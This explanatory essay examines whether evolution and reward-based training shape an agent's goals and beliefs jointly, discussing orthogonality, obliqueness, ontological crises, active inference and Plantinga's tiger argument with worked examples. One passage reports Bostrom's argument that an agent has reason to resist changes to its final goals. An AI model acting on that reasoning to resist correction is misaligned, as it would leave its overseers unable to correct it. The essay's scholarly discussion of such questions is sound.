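# How selection shapes goals and world models together

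## The claim that selection shapes goals and beliefs together

Many animals like sweet food. Among their ancestors, those that sought out ripe fruit took in more energy than those that ignored it, left more offspring, and passed the liking on. The animal eats the fruit because it tastes good, without knowing about calories or aiming for a number of descendants. But it does need knowledge to get the fruit. It has to remember which trees bear fruit, recognise ripe fruit by colour or smell, and judge whether a branch will hold. Natural selection shaped the animal's tastes and knowledge at the same time, because its survival depended on both.

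The claim of joint selection is that when evolution or reward-based training produces an agent, its goals and beliefs depend on each other, and some combinations of them never survive. Philosophers and AI researchers have often discussed the two as separate parts of a mind, which a designer could in principle replace one at a time. Selection might be expected to favor accurate beliefs, since they generally help an agent get what it wants, but a mistaken belief can also survive if the agent's goals are off in a way that corrects for it. The central question is when selection makes beliefs accurate and when it preserves such mistakes.

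### Agents, goals and selection

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions, such as a bird, a person or a program that plays Go. Its world model is whatever inside it lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, and its beliefs are the contents of that model. This definition of a world model is loose because there is no agreed tighter one. In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) proposes treating goals as the same type of thing as world models, except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. He admits that he does not know what a world model is. He is dissatisfied with defining it as a device for generating predictions of observations, because this leaves out the interesting part, which is how it arrives at the predictions. He compares this to calling a parliament a device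 for generating laws.

The word "goal" covers two things. An internal goal is one that the agent itself represents and acts on, stated in the concepts of its world model. A revealed goal is what an outside observer would say the agent is for, given what selection preserved. The fruit-eater's internal goal is something sweet, while its revealed goal is to spread its genes. A revealed goal does not require a mind. An observer could say that a growing ice crystal is "for" making more ice, and might even predict the crystal's growth that way. A thing can also have more than one revealed goal. For example, people can spread both genes and ideas, and a childless scholar with many readers spreads only ideas.

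A selection process is any process that keeps or strengthens some agents or policies over others according to their results. A policy is the rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Fitness is the quantity the process favours, which is reproductive success in evolution and reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a training method that gives a program numerical scores for its actions and adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely.

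The essay *Optimisation* warns against confusing selection with foresight. Something may be very good at achieving an outcome because predictions guide its behaviour towards that outcome, or because a selection process picked the behaviour for having had that outcome. Often both are true. The fruit-eater finds fruit by prediction, while its success at leaving offspring is largely due to selection. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* adds that outer optimisation processes, such as evolution and training, use the actual consequences of behaviour and do not model the expected ones. A belief therefore matters to selection only through what the agent does because of it and what happens next. Selection does not act against a false belief that never changes an action, and it favours a false belief that changes an action for the better.

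### The orthogonality thesis

Joint selection is usually contrasted with a thesis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that intelligence and final goals, meaning the things an agent wants for their own sake, are independent, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes a wording of the thesis that includes the important qualifier "in principle".

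Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, using the example of an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The weak form is that such an agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs, because making paperclips is a tractable goal. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, and that its only difficulty is working out which actions lead to many paperclips.

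The argument for the strong form starts from a hypothetical case in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would remember to eat and to grow food in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without being paid. The argument does not cover goals that nobody could pursue even if paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and if this blind spot limited its intelligence.

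Neither form describes which agents arise in practice. Yudkowsky states that the thesis claims at least one such agent is possible, and that it need not hold for every architecture or every way of constructing agents. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework to care about diamonds in the outside world. Evolution and reinforcement learning are also ways of constructing agents, so they could rule out many combinations of goals and beliefs without contradicting the weak form.

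Much of the apparent conflict with the orthogonality thesis comes from its name. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that readers commonly take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", which turns a claim about what is possible into a claim about what is likely. Joint selection contradicts the claim about likelihood. The strong form of the thesis is harder to classify, but joint selection mostly does not contradict it either, because the strong form is about how well an agent achieves its own goal, whereas selection depends on fitness. An ape whose goal was to make paperclips might be superb at making them and leave no offspring. Its line would die out, but this would not be evidence against the strong form.

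*The Obliqueness Thesis* argues, without relying on selection, that goals and intelligence are not independent. An ideal reasoner would update its probabilities exactly as the mathematics requires and always choose the action with the highest expected value on one consistent scale. No agent can compute either in a complex environment. Agents of low intelligence will therefore tend to have beliefs and values far from the ideal, while very intelligent agents will tend towards consistent preferences, since others can take an inconsistent agent's resources through a series of trades that it accepts one by one. This seems right, but it concerns the form of an agent's values, and we can infer little from it about their content, since a perfectly consistent agent may still want paperclips.

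### The argument for joint selection, step by step

The argument starts by distinguishing revealed goals from internal goals. An observer can attribute a revealed goal to anything that lasts and spreads, but an intelligent agent must also have a world model that includes some representation of what it is trying to achieve.

An agent's internal goals depend on its world model. What a person would count as a good job, and how much they would value having one, depend on how they understand work, money and standing. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, avoids places that are too hot or too cold, but it has no concept of employment and so cannot want a job. More intelligence loosens this limit but does not remove it. An agent that lives inside the world is smaller than the world, so its model must compress, and some concepts will not fit. This may weaken one of Yudkowsky's arguments for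 orthogonality, which is that formulas exist for agents that can optimise any goal. Those formulas describe agents larger than their environments. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why smaller counterparts should exist for some goals and not for others, but the need to compress may be such a reason.

Revealed goals are not limited to the agent's own concepts, because an observer with more concepts can describe them. A biologist can say that a worm's goal is to spread its genes, even if the worm has no concept of a gene. On this argument, orthogonality is much easier to defend for revealed goals than for internal ones.

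Evolution produces organisms whose revealed goal is to spread their genes, and a brain that predicts is one of many means of doing so. Some brains also model the self as distinct from its surroundings, and this self-model can contain internal goals. These goals are proxies, such as sweetness, warmth or company, that look nothing like "spread my genes". Agents have them because pursuing them tended to serve their ancestors' fitness.

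The last claim is a converse, offered as a conjecture and not a deduction, that selection also shapes the world model so that it can represent goals that serve fitness. For instance, if helping relatives raises fitness, an animal gains from wanting to help them only if it can tell relatives from strangers, so the recognition and the wish would develop together. The world model and goals would then be parts of a single architecture. Since most definitions of intelligence refer to the quality of the world model, intelligence and goals would also depend on each other. Applied to AI systems trained on reward, the same reasoning suggests a narrower range of likely agents than orthogonality allows. Proponents of this reasoning find that encouraging for efforts to make AI want what people intend.

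The claim that animals pursue proxies is ordinary biology, but the converse is weaker, because a world model rich enough to represent useful goals can also represent useless ones. People understand the goal of filling the universe with paperclips, for example, though it never helped any of their ancestors. The conjecture therefore explains, at most, why agents have the concepts needed for useful goals. Something else must explain why agents adopt those goals rather than others that the same concepts allow.

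*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents arise, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, selection favors goals whose pursuit directly involves becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and expanding a world model. If selection has any final destination, on this account, it is the pursuit of intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips, and nothing guarantees that this would suit humans. Yudkowsky's reply to arguments of this kind is that a paperclip-maker that understands the uses of science will do science to make more paperclips, and so will be at no disadvantage against an agent that is curious by nature.

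The reply holds only if the agent can predict the later uses of science at least as well as anyone else, and most agents cannot. An animal cannot work out how eating a fig will affect its chances of having grandchildren, but a built-in taste for figs leads it to eat them anyway. Selection may therefore tie goals to beliefs more loosely in agents that are better at reasoning from means to ends.

### Three mechanisms

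The claim runs together three mechanisms that need different evidence and do not all point the same way.

An agent's concepts limit its goals, because it cannot have an internal goal that its world model cannot represent. This would be true even of an agent designed by hand, so the limit does not require selection, although selection may determine which concepts the agent has. Critics answer that the strong form of the claim already allows for this limit, since a goal too complex to represent is also too complex to pursue.

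Success also depends on accurate beliefs. An animal that wants water but is wrong about where the river is will go thirsty, so selection for finding water also favours a correct map. This ties beliefs to the world far more than to any particular goal, since a correct map also helps an animal find a mate or flee a predator. As Yudkowsky observes, how many paperclips a plan would yield is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone wants paperclips. Taken alone, the demand for accuracy tends to favour orthogonality, because it produces world models that almost any goal could use. But the goal does influence which beliefs need to be accurate, so a fruit-eater needs to be right about figs but not about the stars.

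The remaining mechanism is compensation, in which a goal that departs from fitness offsets an error in beliefs, or the reverse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hawk injures one in a hundred animals that feed in a clearing, and that an injury reduces fitness by 100 units. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, so an animal should feed there whenever the food is worth more than 1 unit. Now suppose the animal believes the risk is one in ten but minds injury only a tenth as much as fitness warrants. It estimates the loss as 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, so its choices still maximize fitness.

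| | Believes the risk is 1 in 100 (true) | Believes the risk is 1 in 10 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Minds injury at 100 (matches fitness) | Expected loss 1: behaves well | Expected loss 10: passes up good food |
| Minds injury at 10 (too little) | Expected loss 0.1: takes bad risks | Expected loss 1: behaves well |

Goals and beliefs form a compatible pair when together they produce behaviour good enough to survive selection. The table contains two such pairs. Correcting only the belief of the animal with the double error would harm it, so its goals and beliefs are bound to each other in a way that neither the limit of concepts nor the demand for accuracy implies.

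Compensation is also fragile. Suppose the same animal comes to a frozen pond with accurate beliefs about thin ice. If it minds every injury at a tenth of the proper weight, it will walk onto ice it should avoid. The double error is safe only if the animal overestimates all dangers by the same factor or has a separate attitude to each danger. The more decisions a single belief or goal affects, the harder it is for one error to cancel another in all of them, and the more selection should favour getting both right.

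### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Evolution and reinforcement learning both act on results. Evolution acts on a population whose members have inherited differences. Inherited traits that lead to more offspring become more common in the next generation, while what an individual learns in its lifetime mostly dies with it unless others learn it too. Reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy. The policy acts, and a training algorithm compares the rewards that followed different actions and adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. This cycle repeats, often a great many times, and each round starts with the policy as the previous round left it.

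Results about evolution need not apply to training. Proofs about evolution typically test whether a rare mutant could spread through a population that already has a certain pair of traits. That test has no direct counterpart when there is only one policy and no rivals for it to displace. A training algorithm changes the policy in small steps, so the starting point may determine which compatible pair of goals and beliefs it reaches. A language model starts reinforcement learning with an extensive world model that it acquired by learning to predict text. Evolution selects on how many offspring an organism produces over its whole life, while a training algorithm can often credit particular actions within a single attempt, which may expose errors that would cancel out over a lifetime. Fitness in nature also shifts as competitors change, whereas a developer usually fixes the reward rule in advance.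 An animal's taste for sugar is therefore good evidence that selection can produce a proxy goal, but much weaker evidence about which proxies a training run will produce.

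## The argument that a goal needs concepts to state it

Selection can preserve only goals that an agent is capable of having. Part of the case for joint selection is therefore an argument about what an agent's concepts allow it to want. It runs as follows:

1. An internal goal consists of concepts. To want a job, an agent needs some concept of a job.
2. All of an agent's concepts belong to its world model.
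3. An agent can therefore have only the internal goals that its world model can express.
4. An agent that lives inside its world is smaller than the world, so its model must leave things out.
5. Therefore no such agent, however intelligent, can have every possible goal.

The example of the roundworm, which cannot want a job, illustrates the first three steps. The last two steps apply the same limit to every mind, including a superintelligent one.

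### Testing the steps

The first step follows from the definition of an internal goal. How much an agent can aim at without having the relevant concept is still an open question.

An agent's goal might be only to maximize a reward signal, as in designs like AIXI-tl. Such a goal needs almost no concepts, and it keeps its meaning however much the agent's model changes. Peter de Blanc finds this kind of goal unsatisfactory in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) because designers care about changes in the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

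An agent can also want something it can refer to but not describe. A patient can want whatever treatment the doctor judges best while knowing nothing about the treatments. This goal still requires concepts, such as "doctor", but far fewer than a full description would. An agent's concepts therefore limit its goals less than they first appear to, at least for agents with enough concepts to refer to things in this way.

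The argument is right that a small agent cannot represent every goal, but it rules out hardly any goal that a person would think to name. An invented world with ten features, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If a goal simply marks each state as good or bad, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals, and writing out an arbitrary one takes 1,024 bits. An agent with 100 bits of memory for its goal can hold at most 2¹⁰⁰ different goals, a tiny fraction of the total. But nearly all of the excluded goals have no pattern, so they have no description much shorter than the full list of which states are good. A goal such as "keep feature three on" takes only a few bits, and wanting fruit or paperclips is more like this.

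The limit also applies only to simple minds, which cannot have complex goals. A complex mind can still have a simple goal, such as making paperclips.

### How much survives the main reply

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that they never denied the limit. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take up too much memory. He added that an agent may count as having a motivation only if the motivation is connected to how the agent makes decisions, which also takes computing power. He regarded these as weak constraints that leave the main idea intact. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also notes that simple agents may not be able to entertain some goals. So the worm is not a counterexample to the thesis as Bostrom, its best-known proponent, stated it.

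It is not a counterexample to the strong form either. Yudkowsky tests that form by asking whether someone could pursue the goal for pay, and a worm offered food for holding down a job would still fail. So the difficulty comes from the goal itself, not from wanting it for its own sake. An agent must be able to recognise a good outcome to search for actions that lead to one, so the difficulty of representing the goal is already part of the difficulty of pursuing it.

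This reply is largely right, but it leaves out agents that serve a goal someone else represents. A guide dog helps its owner get to work without any concept of employment, because a trainer shaped its habits and the owner chooses the route. The dog cannot have the goal of getting its owner to work, though it can serve that goal for a reward. Evolved and trained agents are often in the same position, since the selection process sets the standard of success and the agent need not know what it is. But the strong form is about agents that plan towards a goal they understand, so the example barely weakens it.

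The argument supports only the modest claim that the goals open to an evolved or trained agent depend on its concepts, and that selection influences which concepts it has. This does not refute orthogonality, but it does imply that a goal can become unclear when the concepts in it change.

### When the world model changes

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to a model. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to tell which states meet its goal.

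People face milder versions of the problem. Someone who likes sweet food and then learns some chemistry may wonder whether they like sugar or only its taste. Their ancestors had no reason to distinguish the two, but artificial sweeteners provide the taste without the sugar.

De Blanc proposes a procedure for restating the goal. The agent has a utility function U, which gives a number to each state of its old model. It needs a mapping φ from the states of the new model back to those of the old. It can then value each new state at whatever U gives to the matching old state. The match may be uncertain, so φ assigns each new state s a set of probabilities over old states o, and the new value is an average:

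U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o.

The mapping should depend only on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if their structures are nearly the same. To find such a mapping, de Blanc adds a second one from old states to new. With a good pair of mappings, the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get roughly the prediction it would have made directly. A state and its translation should also predict the same sensory inputs. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, adds it up over all actions and in both directions, and searches for the pair of mappings with the smallest total.

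He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. The middle columns of the table give the best mapping his program found and the resulting values. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on old square 3.

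| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 (right end) | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The other goal, old square 3, is harder to carry over. In the corridor of four squares, square 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end, so the agent never had to want one without the other. In a corridor of five, these are squares 3 and 4. The mapping gives full value to square 4 and about half to square 3, but nothing in the old goal makes this the right answer.

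The procedure does not guarantee a single answer either. The program started from random values and found several local optima, which are mappings that no small adjustment would improve, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. A different measure of mismatch could also lead to a different mapping. He describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large ones.

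Even when the mapping from old concepts to new ones is obvious, it may not determine the goal. Suppose a robot believes a track has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its number. Better sensors then show 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten clearly inside each old one. If the robot gives every new position the value of the old position that contains it, it values 90 and 99 equally. But it could also value each new position x at x/10 − 0.45. The average within each block of ten is then the same as before, but the robot now prefers 99 to 90. Both functions are consistent with the robot's old preferences, so choosing between them requires a further preference, such as one for values that change smoothly.

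Ontological crises may be less common than these examples suggest, because the evidence that leads an agent to a new model often also supplies a translation from the old one. Special relativity, for instance, set a limit on speeds and also gave a rule for combining them. Some critics add that an AI whose designers wrote its goal and initial beliefs in the same terms would never abandon those terms. It would either build its new theories out of them or become more and more confused, and its goal would apply as before. This is a fair point about such designs, but neither evolution nor training on reward produces goals and beliefs written in a shared language.

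Selection also cannot distinguish between restatements of a goal that lead to the same actions. An ancestor that liked sugar and one that liked the taste of sugar would have eaten the same fruit and left the same number of offspring. People therefore inherited tastes but no rule for carrying them over to a new world model. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) argues that because goals are relative to an ontology, an agent has to choose its ontology iteratively, building each new one from the last. If so, an agent's eventual goals may depend on the order in which it learned things.

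### The obliqueness thesis

The researcher Jessica Taylor considers ontological change a reason to reject the strong form of orthogonality. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, which holds that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that both are false. She thinks some parts of an agent change with intelligence without converging to one point, so the agent can't be neatly divided into values that stay the same as it becomes more intelligent and beliefs that converge on the truth.

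Taylor argues that an agent's intelligence and its goals will be correlated, because more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies and a utility function is most naturally expressed in some ontology. Paperclips are natural to care about at roughly the human level of understanding, but they become more awkward to care about as a mind comes to think in terms of fundamental physics. Ideally, a new model would only add detail to the old one's structure, but Taylor points out that changes in physics have not worked that way. She compares them to discovering that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected differently, so that the old floor plan fits only if one bends it.

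Taylor also argues that thinking reveals symmetries that affect values. For example, people who believe that remaining the same person depends on keeping the same atoms may give up that belief when they learn that physics does not distinguish between identical arrangements of atoms. She observes that people who have thought more about such questions are more likely to accept such conclusions. This is weak evidence, because people who choose to think about personal identity may already have differed from others.

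Her more technical example is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting many programs bet on them. Some of these statements can't be proved or disproved, so their probabilities may end up almost anywhere, much as values might. But the algorithm keeps revising those probabilities to make them consistent with one another. Such a reasoner has no clean boundary between the parts that reflection changes and the parts it doesn't.

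The main disagreement is whether an agent can always restate a goal faithfully in new concepts. If it can, a change of ontology alters only the goal's wording, and the argument does not threaten orthogonality. If several restatements are equally faithful, something other than the old goal must determine which one the agent adopts, so becoming more intelligent will change what the agent wants. The corridor and track cases support Taylor's view on this point. Critics answer that the failure so far to find a good general method for restating goals is only weak evidence that none exists, and Taylor says a satisfactory method would change her mind.

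Even so, obliqueness probably does not refute the strong form. A person paid for each paperclip would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip after a revolution in physics, so the difficulty seems to come from the goal itself. Unlike an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, though, the paid worker can ask the customer what counts.

These arguments also do not establish how strongly intelligence shapes values. Taylor guesses that the two are about three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but she admits that it is unclear what question this answers. Non-uniqueness shows that goals can drift as models improve, but not that they drift towards any particular endpoint.

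### Goals as a kind of expectation

Some researchers go further and treat goals and beliefs as the same kind of state. The most developed version of this view is active inference, a framework from neuroscience and cognitive science in which an agent constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to reduce its prediction error. The framework has no separate notion of reward and represents the agent's goals as a probability distribution that makes preferred states likely, as if the agent expected to get what it wants.

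Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, set out how such a distribution guides action. For each plan π, the agent predicts how likely it is to end up in each state s. Call this prediction Q(s | π), and call the preference distribution P*(s). A quantity known as risk measures the gap between them:

risk(π) = Σ Q(s | π) × ln [Q(s | π) / P*(s)], summed over the states s.

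Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fruit-eater's preference distribution gives 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. It predicts that one tree will leave it fed with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The risk is about 0.04 for the first tree and 1.36 for the second, so it heads for the first. The full calculation also favours plans that would teach the fruit-eater about its surroundings.

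Goals and beliefs can both be written as probability distributions and still differ in whether evidence updates them. In the version that Torresan and colleagues describe, the agent learns from experience how its actions change the world, but someone has to fix its preference distribution in advance, because agents of this kind generally cannot learn what they ought to do.

The same researchers found that preferences can nevertheless influence what an agent learns. They trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Some agents preferred only the final square, while others had intermediate goals that marked out a route. There were ten agents of each type, and each had 200 attempts of five steps. When the intermediate goals were strict, all ten agents succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about how the grid worked.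 Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six shortest routes. The agents' goals affected their world models by determining what they experienced. However, the grid is tiny. The experimenters also chose the preferences by hand, so the result shows how learning can link goals and world models but not how selection does.

Richard Ngo proposes treating goals as the same type of thing as world models, an idea that has much in common with active inference. He doubts that representations of goals and concepts are fully distinct. He suggests that, in people, having a goal is often roughly the same as having a deep-rooted belief that achieving it would be good, where "good" is a vague notion they rarely examine. If so, whatever pushes a mind to simplify its concepts should also push it to simplify its goals. He regards this as compatible with orthogonality,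 because the claim that goals are completely independent of intelligence would be much more extreme. It would imply that a superintelligence is as likely as a person to have goals involving phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

The phlogiston example is persuasive. The argument about simplicity is less so, because a more capable mind may represent each thing more compactly but also represents more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and a person's more complex than a dog's.

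### Should evidence change a goal?

The standard objection to merging goals and beliefs is that a belief should change with evidence and a goal should not. An animal that finds a tree bare should stop believing that the tree has fruit, but it should not stop wanting fruit. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, although he does not think that the orthogonality thesis depends on it. He also argues that an agent has reason to resist changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. It can still revise its plans and subgoals freely.

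The objection is strong against the claim that preferences are ordinary expectations. An animal that expects to be fed nine days in ten, and then goes hungry for weeks, ought to lower its expectation. If that expectation were also its desire for food, it would want food less and less as it starved. Active inference avoids this result only by not letting evidence update the preference distribution, which means that its preferences are not ordinary expectations.

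The objection is weaker as a description of real minds. Bostrom himself says an agent might deliberately change its final goals to make a promise credible, or because it wants to become the kind of agent that has different values. It may also discard part of a goal that takes a lot of memory to store and is unlikely to affect a decision, which is another way for limited memory to shape what an agent wants. He adds that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are.

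Evolution also does not favor keeping goals and beliefs separate. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will tend to avoid that food afterwards. It may have learned that the food is dangerous, or it may have come to dislike the taste. An observer who sees only that the rat avoids the food cannot tell whether a belief or a goal changed.

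## Whether selection on behaviour can tell beliefs from desires

A rat that avoids a poisonous food is equally likely to survive whether it believes the food is harmful or just dislikes it. This is the basis of the strongest objection to the idea that selection restricts what agents believe and want. If many pairs of beliefs and desires lead to the same behaviour, almost any belief could survive selection as long as a suitable desire came with it.

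### Paul and the tiger

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the objection its best-known form in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). He imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who sees a tiger coming. Paul might run because he knows that tigers are dangerous and he wants to live. But he would also escape if he wanted a tiger to eat him, thought this one was unlikely to do it, and ran off to look for a better one. Plantinga's other example is a hominid who thinks "that is a witch-tree" whenever anyone else would think "that is a tree". This false belief leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

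Plantinga uses these cases to argue against naturalism, which he understands to include the view that there is no God. In Stephen Law's (2012) account of the argument, human minds are reliable if they produce more true beliefs than false ones, in the actual world and in similar ones. Plantinga claims that human minds would probably not be reliable if naturalism were true and they had evolved. If he is right, anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution. Only the step from behaviour to belief bears on joint selection, and people can accept or reject that step whatever they think about God.

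Even if Plantinga is right about Paul, selection still eliminates some combinations of beliefs and desires. A hominid who wanted a tiger to eat him and had accurate beliefs about tigers would not live long. Paul's case therefore challenges only the claim that selection restricts beliefs or desires taken separately.

### Which beliefs were available

The main reply comes from Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*. Zebras run away from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because machine guns were never among the variations that ancestral zebras had, not because running away works better. Selection could likewise act only on belief systems that some ancestor actually had, but Plantinga considers all the false ones that someone could conceive of. Fitelson and Sober cite a 1997 work by the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the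 same point.

They doubt that anyone could successfully defend the claim that human ancestors had useful systems of false belief. This puts the burden of proof on Plantinga but does not show that such systems were absent.

The reply is more convincing for Paul than for the witch-trees. Paul needs a strange desire and a strange belief at the same time. An ancestor with ordinary beliefs who began to want a tiger to eat him would have died, and so would one with ordinary desires who began to think tigers harmless. A small error is less dangerous and may last long enough for a matching one to appear. The witch-tree belief needs no strange desire, but someone who holds it still recognises trees, remembers where they are and knows which ones bear fruit. The part of their world model about witches is false but doesn't affect what they do, and the parts that do are accurate.

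Law adds that the content of a belief is conceptually linked to the behaviour it produces. For example, if some state in an animal's brain reliably sends it to the river when it is thirsty, that is much of the reason for calling the state a belief that the river has water. So an observer cannot assign just any content to Paul's beliefs. This seems right about extreme cases, but it doesn't help an observer choose between two sets of beliefs and desires that fit an animal's behaviour equally well.

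Fitelson and Sober also object to treating reliability as a single property, since selection may make some kinds of belief more accurate than others. They would not be surprised if evolution had made people good at forming beliefs about practical matters that affect survival, and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science.

### False alarms

Some false beliefs can be advantageous even without a strange desire to compensate for them. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that an animal that infers danger from slight evidence may leave more offspring than one that waits for better evidence, even though it will be wrong more often. Christopher Stephens, in a 2001 paper on when true beliefs are selectively advantageous, called this the "better safe than sorry" argument.

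Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, gives the example of two mice. The jumpy mouse runs from anything that approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The calm mouse runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. It has fewer false alarms, but it may not survive a cat without whiskers.

Whether the jumpy mouse is less reliable depends on which of two kinds of reliability is meant, a distinction Nanay borrows from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Cartesian reliability is the probability that there is a cat, given that the mouse believes there is one. Jamesian reliability is the probability that the mouse believes there is a cat, given that there is one. The jumpy mouse has low Cartesian and high Jamesian reliability. The two trade off against each other, and the best balance depends on the environment. If food is scarce and running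 burns a lot of energy, for instance, selection may go against the jumpy mouse. *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (2020) similarly argues that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that take none.

However, the mice seem to need false beliefs only because Nanay's example treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foraging changes an animal's fitness by −20 units if a predator is nearby and by +2 if not, while hiding changes it by 0. If the probability of a predator is p, the expected payoff from foraging is

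−20p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 22p,

which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. An animal that hides whenever the risk is 10% will find nine times out of ten that there was no predator. If its inner alarm means "predator", the alarm is usually false. If it means "enough risk to hide", the alarm is correct every time. An animal with accurate probabilities and a suitable fear of predators can be cautious without believing anything false.

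Many animals may not have separate beliefs and desires. In 1995 the philosopher Ruth Millikan wrote about representations that describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, for example, the call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come. Millikan considers such representations more basic than ones that only describe or only direct.

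Paul's case can't arise in an animal that has only representations like these, because it has no separate false belief that a desire could compensate for. The objection applies to animals that store beliefs and desires separately. But a major advantage of storing them separately is that an animal can use one belief for many purposes, which makes it harder for a desire to cancel out a false belief.

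The same issue affects Nanay's own conclusion that selection favours accuracy about the properties that guide an action, though not accurate representation in general. To pick up an apple, an animal has to represent its position, size and weight in relation to its own body. Yet an error in movement could cancel an error in one of these representations. An animal that saw every apple as two centimetres closer than it was could still grasp it if its arm always went two centimetres further than intended. The errors would no longer cancel when the animal used the same sense of distance to jump or dodge, unless its legs had a matching error too.

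### How probability and utility trade off

The objection has a simple mathematical core. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over the possible states s,

where P(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s and U(a, s) is how much it values taking action a in that state. Only the product of the two affects the total, which is why an animal that exaggerated the risk from hawks could still choose well if it minded injury less.

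The table compares two animals deciding whether to forage. The accurate animal has true beliefs and values outcomes by their effect on fitness. The mismatched animal greatly overestimates the risk of attack but cares less about being attacked and more about a safe meal.

| | Accurate animal | Mismatched animal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a predator | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of no predator | 0.9 | 0.5 |
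| Utility of foraging with a predator present | −20 | −4 |
| Utility of foraging with no predator | +2 | +3.6 |
| Expected utility of foraging | −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 | −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 |
| Utility of hiding | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | Hides | Hides |

The same can be done with any number of states. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by k(s), and divide the utility of every action in that state by k(s). The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, Z. Then

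P′(s) = k(s) × P(s) / Z,  U′(a, s) = U(a, s) / k(s),  and so EU′(a) = EU(a) / Z.

Every action's expected utility changes by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. In the table, k is 5 for the state with a predator and 5/9 for the state without one, and Z happens to be 1. The method doesn't work for an agent that gives zero probability to a state that matters, because any utility multiplied by zero is still zero.

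New evidence about the predator does not make the two animals behave differently either. Suppose both know that birds sing with probability 0.4 when a predator is nearby and 0.8 when there is none. When they hear birdsong, they apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of birdsong in that state, then rescaling. The accurate animal's probability of a predator falls from 0.1 to about 0.05, and its expected utility of foraging rises to about +0.84. The mismatched animal's probability falls from 0.5 to one third, and its expected utility rises to about +1.07. Both now forage. The evidence multiplies each state's probability by the same number for both animals, so they always switch between hiding and foraging at the same point, however many clues they receive.

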